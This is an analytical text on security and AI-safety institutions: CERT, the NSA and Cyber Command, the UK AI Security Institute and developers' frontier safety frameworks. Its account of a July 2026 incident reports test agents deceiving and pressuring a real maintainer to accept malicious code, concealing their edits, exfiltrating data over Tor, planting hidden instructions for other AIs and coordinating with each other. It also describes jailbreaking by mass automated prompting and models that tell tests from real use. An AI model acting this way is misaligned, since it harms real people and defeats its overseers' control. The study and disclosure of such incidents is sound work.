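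*With Microscope and Tweezers*, by two members of the MIT team (Eichin and Rochlis, 1989), calls the decision to shut off email a serious mistake. The shutdown delayed some critical messages by as much as twenty hours and did not stop the worm, which had other ways of spreading. A friend of Morris's at Harvard posted an anonymous warning early on Thursday with advice on how to block the worm, but a closed mail machine held it up until most sites no longer needed it. Researchers at the Los Alamos laboratory received conflicting repairs and had no specialist to tell them which to trust. Almost a month later, some sites had still not reconnected.

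### Where the figure of 6,000 came from

The usual estimate is that the worm infected 6,000 computers, and the FBI repeated it in 2018. GAO found that the number came from press accounts, which had reportedly relied on an estimate that a tenth of MIT's own machines had the worm. Somebody had then applied this proportion to the whole Internet:

60,000 × 0.10 = 6,000.

The worm could infect only two makes of computer, and other sites had them in different proportions from MIT. The programmer Paul Graham, who says he was there when people worked out the figure, later wrote that even the one-tenth infection rate was a guess. He added that nobody could check it afterwards, because restarting an infected computer erased the evidence.

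A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network estimated that the Morris worm had infected between 1,000 and 3,000 computers. He put the cost at between $100,000 and $10 million, but two government laboratories alone reported losses of $172,500, more than his lower figure. There was no official count, partly because no organisation was responsible for making one.

### An emergency team with no authority

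The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) had created the Internet's forerunner, the Arpanet. In mid-November 1988 it set up the Computer Emergency Response Team, later the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). DARPA funded research and did not normally run services, so it put the team in the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. It was already funding the institute to bring new software methods into defence systems.

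The centre had five staff, and more than 100 computer specialists agreed to be on call. DARPA expected to pay for it until Internet users recognised its value and other money became available, probably within three to five years. DARPA also expected the team to define its role and procedures as it gained experience, which is close to Moorman and Miner's definition of improvisation.

CERT was to coordinate the response to emergencies, handle information about software flaws and their fixes, and promote better security. GAO wrote that "CERT has no authority, although it can make recommendations." It could not inspect a site, order a manufacturer to fix its software, or make a customer install the fix.

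Two break-ins in November and December 1988 showed how much the team would have to achieve by persuasion. In October, Berkeley had issued a repair for a flaw in its software, which also revealed the flaw to intruders. Mitre, a research company, installed the repair on many of its computers but missed the one the intruders entered. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory repaired its machines that ran Berkeley's software, but it had others from a manufacturer that had not yet issued its own version of the repair. Manufacturers had some excuse for delay. One told GAO that it had to prepare about a dozen versions of each repair, and that sending them to thousands of customers could cost millions of dollars.

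CERT's influence therefore depended on trust. Universities and companies would report break-ins only if they trusted the team to keep their names private. Manufacturers wanted it to keep flaws secret until they had a fix, and for years it usually did. But this secrecy made sense only if manufacturers worked quickly, and many had little reason to hurry while the public knew nothing. In 1993 impatient specialists started a mailing list, Bugtraq, that published flaws in detail. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish a flaw 45 days after receiving the report, whether or not a fix existed. The deadline gave it some leverage over manufacturers without any new legal power.

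GAO had recommended that the president's science adviser create a stronger body, an interagency group that would set security policy and direction for the whole Internet and coordinate the new emergency teams. No one gained that much authority over the Internet, and the teams had to coordinate themselves.

The Department of Energy had begun building its own team in February 1989. That October another worm spread through a network the department shared with NASA, and the separate teams had trouble communicating. In 1990 they formed the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, which also has no power to give orders. To join, a team needs sponsors among the existing members to vouch for it. The forum now has more than 700 member teams.

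The new teams copied the model partly because of its reputation, as DiMaggio and Powell would expect, but also because they faced much the same problem as CERT had. Attacks crossed the boundaries between organisations, and no single owner could command a response. Since 2016, European Union law has also required every member state to have at least one such team.

### An infected flash drive

In October 2008 NSA analysts found a program on a classified military network that was trying to contact an outside computer for instructions. Two years later William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the infection had begun when someone put an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the infection the most significant breach of US military computers ever. The military named its response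 Operation Buckshot Yankee.

The *Washington Post* reported in 2011 that NSA specialists had worked through the night to find a way to make the program shut itself down. In November 2008 the military banned flash drives, although troops in Iraq and Afghanistan used them to move files where network connections were poor. The ban lasted more than a year, and the cleanup took about 14 months. An officer involved later recalled asking how many computers the military had on its networks and getting no answer for over a month.

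Some participants doubted Lynn's account of a deliberate attack, because the program was a variant of a fairly ordinary one. Nobody has shown publicly that it got any secrets out. But the infection had reached networks that officers believed were safe because they were separate from the Internet, and the response had exposed an awkward division of labour. A task force under the head of the Defense Information Systems Agency defended the military's networks, while another unit, commanded by NSA director General Keith Alexander, prepared attacks on foreign ones.

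### Two units and a borrowed director

In November 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates put the defensive task force under Alexander's operational control as well. In June 2009 he ordered the military to merge the two units into US Cyber Command. The command began work in May 2010 with Alexander in charge, and reached what the military calls full operational capability that October. For its first eight years Cyber Command was part of Strategic Command, which had taken over the nuclear forces from Strategic Air Command.

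The new command shared the NSA's campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, and relied on its staff, equipment and expertise. MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie* describes the shared leadership, or "dual hat", as a temporary measure while the command matured. Alexander had already run both the NSA and the attack unit since 2005. The infection provided the occasion to extend that arrangement, a pattern Cohen, March and Olsen would recognise. The NSA had also just shown that it could find and stop an intruder.

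The Pentagon gave less thought to the people the command would need in the long run. General Joshua Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, told senators that when the department established the command and then its operational teams, it had not fully projected what sustained operations would require. Rudd, who now leads both organisations, described the force as ready but too small for the threat.

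### Listening to a network or shutting it down

The NSA and Cyber Command often need access to the same foreign computers, but for different purposes. A spy inside an enemy's network usually wants to stay there unnoticed, perhaps for years. A military operation that disables the network reveals that somebody was inside, and may also expose the intruder's tools, so that defenders elsewhere can block them. The NSA was organized on the assumption that secrecy was worth protecting for as long as possible, while a military command has to be willing to give it up at the right moment.

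In 2008, US military specialists shut down an online forum that the CIA and Saudi intelligence had set up to identify extremists, the *Washington Post* reported in 2010. American commanders believed that militants were using the forum to plan attacks on troops in Iraq, and the specialists shut it down over the CIA's objections. The operation also accidentally disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas.

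The two organisations also work under different laws. Cyber Command conducts military operations mainly under Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. The NSA gathers intelligence under other authorities, including Title 50, which covers national security and intelligence. An operator who enters a computer to collect information could need separate authority to damage it, although the technical steps might be nearly the same. The distinction also affects oversight. A covert action requires a written presidential finding and a report to the congressional intelligence committees, while the armed services committees oversee military operations. In 2018, Congress removed some of the uncertainty about which rules applied by classifying secret military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which is exempt from the covert-action rules.

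### Five attempts to settle the question

Successive administrations considered separating the two posts:

| Year | Who considered it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Advisers whom President Obama appointed after Edward Snowden revealed NSA surveillance | They recommended a split, but Obama kept the joint post |
| 2016 | Defense Secretary Ashton Carter and James Clapper, the director of national intelligence | They favoured a split and Obama agreed, but Congress set conditions |
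| 2020 | Pentagon officials in the last weeks of Trump's first term | They tried to force a split and failed |
| 2022 | A review group under Joseph Dunford, a retired general | It favoured keeping the joint post |
| 2025 | Trump's second administration | It considered a split and dropped the idea |

Under conditions Congress set in 2016, Cyber Command and the NSA must share a leader until Cyber Command has its own command systems and the tools to operate separately. In 2025, administration officials also worried that ending this arrangement would take up to three years and reassembling the organisations another three, according to The Record's *Cyber Command, NSA to remain under single leader as officials shelve plan*.

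The defence act for 2026 further protects the joint post by barring the Pentagon from spending money to reduce the commander's responsibilities or authorities, The Record reports in *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. Rudd promised at his confirmation hearing in January 2026 to keep the arrangement under review, and took over both organisations after the Senate confirmed him in March. In September he began a rapid reorganisation of the NSA into five "mission centers". Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was still unclear how this would change the agency's relationship with Cyber Command.

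In June, the National Academies were still studying whether the United States needs a separate military service for cyberspace, according to MeriTalk's *Sutton*, a report on a speech by the Pentagon's head of cyber policy.

### Should the joint post survive?

Supporters of having one person lead both the NSA and Cyber Command argue that military operations in cyberspace depend unusually heavily on intelligence. A commander cannot disable a foreign network without access to it and knowledge of how it works, and the NSA often has both. A single leader can weigh the value of continuing to listen against that of acting, and decide quickly. In 2018, for example, General Paul Nakasone combined staff from both organisations to protect the US midterm elections. Cyber Command reportedly blocked the Internet access of a Russian propaganda company on election day.

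If the work itself creates the dependence, the arrangement may deserve to last whatever its origins. Many of its strongest advocates, including Nakasone and Rudd, have held the joint post and so have an interest in it. But two other advocates, Dunford and General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had never held it. Caine wrote in 2025 that the arrangement lets both organisations do better than either could alone.

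Opponents say the two jobs are too big for one person. Some are also uncomfortable with a military officer running the world's largest spy agency, and some intelligence officials think Cyber Command takes resources from the NSA. In 2017, after leaving office, Carter wrote that Cyber Command had disappointed him in the campaign against Islamic State, and that when it did produce something useful, the intelligence agencies tended to delay or resist its use to protect their sources.

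His complaint is good evidence that spying and fighting conflict, but weaker evidence for splitting the joint post. Separate leaders would still disagree about when to give up access to a network, and the defense secretary or the president would have to decide. That would be slower than letting one officer settle the matter privately, as the joint post allows, but the decision would go to someone who ran neither organisation.

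The estimate that separating the organisations would take six years shows how much Cyber Command has come to depend on the NSA, but it is little help in deciding whether one person should lead both. Collingridge described technologies that become hard to control once other things depend on them, and the same has happened to the shared leadership post. Congress's conditions were a sensible precaution against a hasty split. But while Cyber Command can use the NSA's systems through a shared commander, it has less reason to build the independent systems it needs to meet those conditions.

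## The UK AI Security Institute: a testing body built inside a government department

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a British government body that tests frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, often before release. It has about 100 staff, and it cannot demand a model or block a release. The government announced it in April 2023 as a taskforce inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers have since changed its name three times and broken up the department that housed it. Its staff took many of their first testing methods from companies and nonprofits. In July 2026 one of its testing practices went wrong, when models under test began trying to trick real people on the open internet.

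### Four names in two years

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the Frontier AI Taskforce in June 2023. DSIT then had roughly 1,500 civil servants, only one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had paused his doctorate to join that April, according to the taskforce's first progress report.

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, traces the institute to a Downing Street meeting in May 2023 with the heads of the AI developers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. According to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, he recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. A month before the meeting, the government had announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million. (A foundation model is a large AI model that developers can adapt to many tasks.) Besides working on safety, the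 taskforce was to find uses for AI in public services and strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. By the time the executives came to Downing Street, ministers therefore had a funded body but no chair for it yet. This sequence fits Cohen, March and Olsen's garbage can model.

In September 2023 the team became the Frontier AI Taskforce. The new name signalled a focus on dangers from the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

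The largest formal change came that November, when Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute at an international summit at Bletchley Park. DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) left the institute with safety research and evaluations (structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards work), while the department kept the other two jobs. The document also made the institute permanent and promised to fund it at the 2024–25 level for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money. Its mission was to "minimise surprise" from advances in AI. DSIT said the institute was not a regulator, would not declare any system safe, and would not be responsible for release decisions.

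In February 2025 a Labour minister, Peter Kyle, replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The government also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Sims's *Security Matters* quotes Hogarth as saying that the focus had been on security from the start. He was partly right, because the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had joined the advisory board in 2023. But DSIT's original plan also included testing for bias and discrimination. Some of the wider work continued, including a study of how chatbots can shift people's political opinions.

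In July 2026 a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, divided DSIT's functions among other departments. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of ministers. The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the break-up a mistake that would make digital policy harder to coordinate. The institute survived the break-up but still had no statute of its own.

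### What the taskforce borrowed

Ministers said in 2023 that they had modelled the AI taskforce on the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's supply of Covid-19 vaccines. Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, had led it and reported directly to the prime minister, and Hogarth's appointment followed the same pattern. But the Vaccine Taskforce could offer companies large contracts for their vaccines, and a separate regulator with legal powers decided whether each vaccine was safe enough to use. The AI taskforce was not buying anything from the companies it dealt with, and no regulator was waiting to act on its findings.

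As an investor, Hogarth could move quickly and knew the industry, but he also had interests in it. He had been an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after his appointment. The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 *The New York Times* reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion. The same difficulty came up with Matt Clifford, the vice-chair of the 2023 advisory board. By September 2026 he had taken a role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter to the AI minister, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this a clear conflict of interest. Her complaint concerned ARIA, not the institute.

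Most of the early technical knowledge came from nonprofits and universities. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that had already tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models for the ability to copy themselves and adapt without human help, became a partner. The two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on new ways to govern technology, joined on secondment. Yarin Gal became research director while keeping his post at Oxford. After 11 weeks the taskforce's researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience in frontier AI, compared with the three that Rajkumar alone had brought. The government gained expertise quickly this way, but it also began with tests that other people had designed.

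The national-security members of the advisory board supplied very sensitive knowledge that the nonprofits could not. DSIT argued that only governments can run certain tests, because testers need such knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon.

The institute also had to pay more than most of the civil service. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year. AI companies still offer far more, and many of the institute's staff have turned down packages worth millions for what some call a "tour of duty". These people eventually leave, so the institute has to keep recruiting.

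### How it obtained models without a law

In 2023 Sunak announced that the leading companies would give the taskforce priority access to their systems. At Bletchley Park that November, 11 countries and several developers made a further agreement, but accounts of it differ. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) described an agreement to collaborate on safety evaluations. MPs on the science committee described a firmer one, under which developers would submit new models for testing, according to a statement that WiredGov published in May 2024.

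By that time the institute had tested at least one model before its release. But Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs found the institute had been unable to get some developers' models. They wanted the next government to name any company that refused.

Companies benefited from taking part because the institute's specialists attacked their models, privately explained the flaws they found, and allowed time to fix them. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break safeguards, told *The New York Times* that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". The institute's access therefore depended on being helpful and discreet. That is a reasonable basis for cooperation, but it gives the institute little leverage over a company that does not want help.

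### What a pre-release evaluation involves

The details vary between models, but an evaluation generally goes like this:

1. The developer gives the institute access to a version of the model before release. For some tests the institute can switch off the developer's classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, so that it can measure what the model itself can do.
2. The testers choose the subjects. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the American and British institutes, tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they covered biology, cyberattacks, software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Their test of OpenAI's o1 model covered the first three.
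3. The testers measure the model's abilities. They may ask it technical questions, or set it up as an agent, a program that uses software tools and works through many steps without a person directing each one. The institute runs many of these tests on Inspect, software it wrote and has published for anyone to use.
4. Other specialists attack the safeguards. *The New York Times* watched four of them ask a chatbot for help making anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. They took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot.
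5. The testers check and interpret the results. For o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) each ran independent tests and then helped each other improve their methods and understand the findings.
6. The institute reports its findings to the developer, which can make changes and come back. It shares some results with security agencies and publishes others. The developer decides whether to release the model.

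In July 2026 the institute warned that estimates of a model's cyber risk depend on how much computing power the testers use, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A model may score poorly only because the testers stopped too soon, so tests that use little computing power can make it look safer than it is.

### The 32-step network attack

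The institute tests agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks on ranges, which are simulated computer networks that an agent can break into without harming anyone. One range represents a company's network and takes 32 steps to get through, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the whole attack. It did so in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Anthropic had kept the model from the public because it feared how people could use the model's hacking ability, and the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access. In May a later version finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

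The improvement from three to six could be due to chance. If the two versions were equally good and the nine successes fell at random among the 20 attempts, the later version would still have six or more of them about 18 per cent of the time. The April result is stronger evidence, because no earlier model had finished the range.

These results came when the institute and ministers already believed that progress was fast. In an open letter to business leaders that spring, two ministers wrote that the relevant skills of frontier models seemed to be doubling roughly every four months, according to Crowdfund Insider's *UK Government in Discussions with Anthropic for Limited Access to Claude Mythos* (2026). At that rate they would grow eightfold in a year:

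2^(12 ÷ 4) = 2³ = 8.

In May the institute found that the newest models were ahead of its own trend. Once a model finishes a range most of the time, that range can no longer measure how much better the next model is, so the institute needed harder ranges. In July, it lost control of some of the agents while comparing a new range with an existing one.

### Nineteen actions nobody had approved

The comparison involved seven models and 122 runs. The agents worked inside virtual machines, which separated them from the institute's other systems, but the testers had deliberately given them access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers.

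On the morning of 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Within an hour of the alert they had stopped every run. The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of the runs. Its figures break down as follows:

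| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The overall rate was 8 per cent, but the rate for Mythos 5 was 21 per cent. Neither figure is a good guide to how often this would happen elsewhere, because most of the actions were part of one long effort by a single Mythos 5 agent, and some agents built on what others had left behind.

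That agent looked up the open-source project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press one maintainer to accept its code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent files and messages to real people and planted hidden instructions for other AI systems to find. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

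The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. It admitted that several cases had come close to causing harm, and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert. It was also unsure how far the agents' behaviour reflected a belief that they were in a fictional exercise.

The agents were trying to solve their assigned challenge. In some runs, the testers had written the task incorrectly, so it seemed to have no permitted solution. That error does not fully explain the agents' behaviour, because they also went out of bounds when their instructions were correct. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because the testers had not thought that models with ordinary safety training needed that instruction.

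The more basic mistake concerned internet access, which testers had allowed so that agents could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. This was a sensible risk with earlier models, which could do little damage with it. The institute admitted that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its own results from April and May had already shown that a model could carry out a long attack by itself. The institute seems to have had a gap between its findings and its rules for running tests, the same kind of gap that Holley saw in armed forces.

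The institute has since changed several of these rules. Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and they are adding to the ranges the detailed network controls they already used in other evaluations. They are also introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test, and extra checks that each task has a legitimate solution. They are searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. The institute plans an outside review by METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals, which helped the taskforce in 2023.

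The institute described the episode as the kind of behaviour it exists to uncover. That is a fair description of the finding, but general security monitoring caught the agents, and the earliest unsanctioned behaviour occurred on 25 July, three days before the alert. The institute deserves more credit for publishing an unflattering account of its own decisions.

### What goodwill was worth in September 2026

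Anthropic released a newer model, Mythos 5.1, to selected partners on 1 September without first giving it to the institute. The *Financial Times* reported that this had never happened with a major model, although MPs had complained of refusals in 2024. Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had reviewed them. Bloomberg's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request.

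Critics had long said that an institute without legal powers could lose its access in this way. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, said that it "has no teeth" and called for mandatory independent testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, told a parliamentary committee that the institute's "trusted relationships" still let it test models that were big jumps in capability. He cited OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which the institute had tested before release, as Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* reported.

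The Trump administration then reversed its request, according to a *Telegraph* report of 11 October cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The next day the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that testing had resumed, including tests of Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The gap in testing was short, so the more alarming predictions look premature for now. But both the request and its reversal came from Washington, and good relations with the companies could not have prevented the request.

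Critics also object that the institute's researchers do not learn how developers train their models. The researchers can see what a finished model does in a test, but they have less evidence about why it does so or whether it would behave differently elsewhere. Narayan told Computer Weekly that working with developers, rather than inspecting them from outside, lets the institute find and fix vulnerabilities before many people use a system. This does not address the objection, because a company can fix a vulnerability without explaining how it trained the model.

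The institute also keeps much of its research private. Some secrecy is justified, because publishing a working anthrax recipe would be dangerous and companies need time to fix flaws. But outsiders cannot easily tell whether a finding is secret because it is dangerous or because it would embarrass a company whose next model the institute hopes to test. Parliament has had some trouble too, and in September its Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting in July had gone unconfirmed for almost two months.

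### Institutes abroad

In May 2024 the institute announced that it wanted to build a network of similar bodies. It already had agreements with the United States and Canada. Nine countries and the European Union launched such a network in San Francisco that November. Jade Leung, the British institute's chief technology officer, visited Australia in 2025, and Australia opened its own centre the following year. China and India have also formed institutes, though they were not founding members of the network.

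DiMaggio and Powell would expect this imitation, but the kind of testing body these governments copied depends on access to models, and few of them have Britain's money or its relationships with developers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, thinks Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. To Washington, according to TNW, a British-led network that relies on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

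### The bill that has not appeared

Labour ministers had earlier been drafting a law on frontier AI, but they never introduced it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* cites media reports that the law would have made companies' voluntary commitments binding and turned the AI Security Institute into an arm's-length body, with more independence from ministers. In April 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2026), repeated the government's position that regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, while the institute supplied evidence. This approach works better for a faulty medical chatbot than for an agent that attacks strangers during a test, before it has been put to use.

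In October Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". His immediate plan was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before the House of Lords, to cover serious AI incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, said in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the announcement contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

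The UK still had no law on frontier AI safety when MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November 2026. They identified ten gaps, including the lack of any legal right to examine models, and noted that companies don't have to act when the institute's assessment differs from their own. They asked for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament. The bill would create a regulator that could pause risky training and prohibit a release, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

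The MPs wanted this regulator to be separate from the institute. With the two separated, developers may speak more freely to testers, who cannot punish them. But the regulator's reach would be limited, because most frontier developers are in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, and a company might accept that to reach British customers, but Parliament could not make an American company hand over a model that the US government had told it to keep in the country.

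## The safety frameworks of AI developers, and how they were written into law

The UK's AI Security Institute can test a model, but the company that built it decides whether to release it. Since September 2023, leading developers have published rules for that decision, called frontier safety frameworks. Each company promises stronger safeguards once its models can do certain dangerous things. Anthropic wrote the first framework, and eleven other companies followed. By the end of 2025, the European Union, California and New York had passed laws that turned such promises into legal duties, although the companies were still finding out which parts of the frameworks worked.

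### How a framework works

A framework is a conditional promise. The company does not yet have a dangerous model, so it writes down what it will do if it builds one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, deals with chemical and biological weapons in four steps:

1. The company names a danger, in this case somebody using a model to make a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
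2. It sets a capability threshold. A model crosses this one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it.
3. It tests its models against the threshold. Anthropic uses quick tests of biological knowledge and has also supported a long laboratory trial.
4. It applies stronger safeguards to models that may have crossed the threshold. Here they include filters that block dangerous requests and answers, rewards for people who find ways round the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

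Anthropic promises to keep these safeguards at least as strong as they are now. For the whole industry, it recommends a standard based on outcomes: every developer should make a strong argument that access to its models, whether through the product or stolen weights, will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee that it will.

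Thresholds for less familiar dangers are harder to write. One of Anthropic's concerns AI that automates AI research, which could make all the other dangers arrive sooner. The company will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Suppose that in a normal year developers use three times as much computing power and make their methods three times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by

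3 × 3 = 9.

Twice the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which multiplies it by

9 × 9 = 81,

and not by 18.

Anthropic clarified this threshold in April 2026 because readers could take it to mean doubling the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the wording again to exclude cases where AI tools speed up research but other obstacles slow it down, leaving overall progress steady. AI could therefore be greatly accelerating the company's research without meeting the second condition. The company admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

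### From one company to twelve

Anthropic published its first version in September 2023, with help from METR, the nonprofit that also worked with the British taskforce. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set.

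More companies signed later. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) counted twelve companies that had published a framework and six, including France's Mistral AI and China's Zhipu AI, that had promised one but not published it.

Anthropic wanted other companies to copy its framework, and hoped to start what it called a "race to the top". DiMaggio and Powell would expect copying in a field where nobody yet knows which methods work. Nine of the twelve frameworks cover two to four kinds of danger, mostly from the same short list, and Stelling and colleagues found that most companies did not explain why they chose those dangers. This looks like imitation, although the list also reflects what many specialists worry about. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, also published a framework in July 2025, with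 "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026).

### Parts made for germs, oil rigs and armies

Anthropic named its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) after the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs, which are closely related to the containment levels in NIH's recombinant DNA guidelines. A laboratory knows how dangerous anthrax is and can prepare the right room before a sample arrives, but an AI developer finds out what a model can do by testing it, when the model is already on the company's computers.

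Anthropic tried to deal with this by testing often and leaving a margin. Its first policy required a sixfold buffer in effective computing power, so that a model would trigger stronger safeguards well before it became dangerous. But the company could not reliably predict what a model would be able to do with six times the computing power, and in October 2024 it replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates.

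AI capabilities also do not increase in steps the way biosafety levels do. A model may be excellent at writing software and poor at planning a laboratory experiment. In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each AI safety level before building models at the level below, because the thresholds did not fall into neat groups. Since February 2026 it has used the levels only for safeguards it already has. It decided that fixed lists of controls for future models were "overly rigid", and it had never fully defined the levels above ASL-3.

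Another difference is that a laboratory uses containment to keep a germ inside, while a developer wants to sell its model to millions of people. The developer therefore has to build much of the containment into the product, where any customer can try to get round it.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The practice comes from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and offshore oil. After an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required offshore operators to submit safety cases to a regulator. Engineers in these industries can usually explain how their equipment works and draw on records of past failures. AI developers understand their systems much less well and have far fewer records to draw on. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in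 September 2026, called safety cases "an aspirational north star". It said they were hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Stelling and colleagues summarise the three main arguments developers can make for a model's safety: it is unable to do the harm, controls would stop it, or it is unlikely to try. Inability is the easiest to show, but that argument becomes less convincing as models improve. Developers also judge their own arguments. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official in charge of the safety policy normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough, whereas an oil company has to satisfy a regulator.

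Red teaming comes from military exercises in which some officers play the enemy. In AI companies, red teams try to get dangerous answers out of a model or break its safeguards. This works only if the team is about as resourceful as the real attackers, who may include anyone with an account. Anthropic currently aims to find more weaknesses through its own red teaming than all the outsiders in its reward programme find combined.

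An AI model might behave differently when it is being tested, unlike a war plan in an exercise. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

Anthropic found most of the problems with its levels while trying to follow its own policy, and recorded them in a public list of changes. Finding a mismatch this way does much less harm than discovering it through an accident or an attack.

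### When the tests stop giving answers

The first difficulties were small. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) listed four ways in which it had fallen short of its policy during the first year. For example, it had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting the best performance out of a model. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models materially less safe, which is plausible. But it responded to three of the four partly by changing the policy, and it extended the permitted interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that a shorter interval led to rushed work.

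A more serious problem appeared when models came close to the thresholds, because developers could not always tell whether a model had crossed one. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time, as a precaution, without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that other companies also released models with extra safeguards that year because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help.

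This "cannot rule out" approach shifts the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model triggered stronger safeguards by failing tests that the company had specified in advance. From October 2024, the company would add the safeguards unless staff could make a positive case that the model was still far enough from the threshold. This is a sensible way to handle inconclusive tests, and it led Anthropic to build better filters than it might otherwise have built.

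The approach was less useful for persuading anyone else. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would give it evidence to take to governments and competitors. Instead, it ended up in what Anthropic (2026) called a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But passing those tests did not show that a novice could make a weapon. The laboratory trial took so long that stronger models were available by the time it ended, and its results were also ambiguous.

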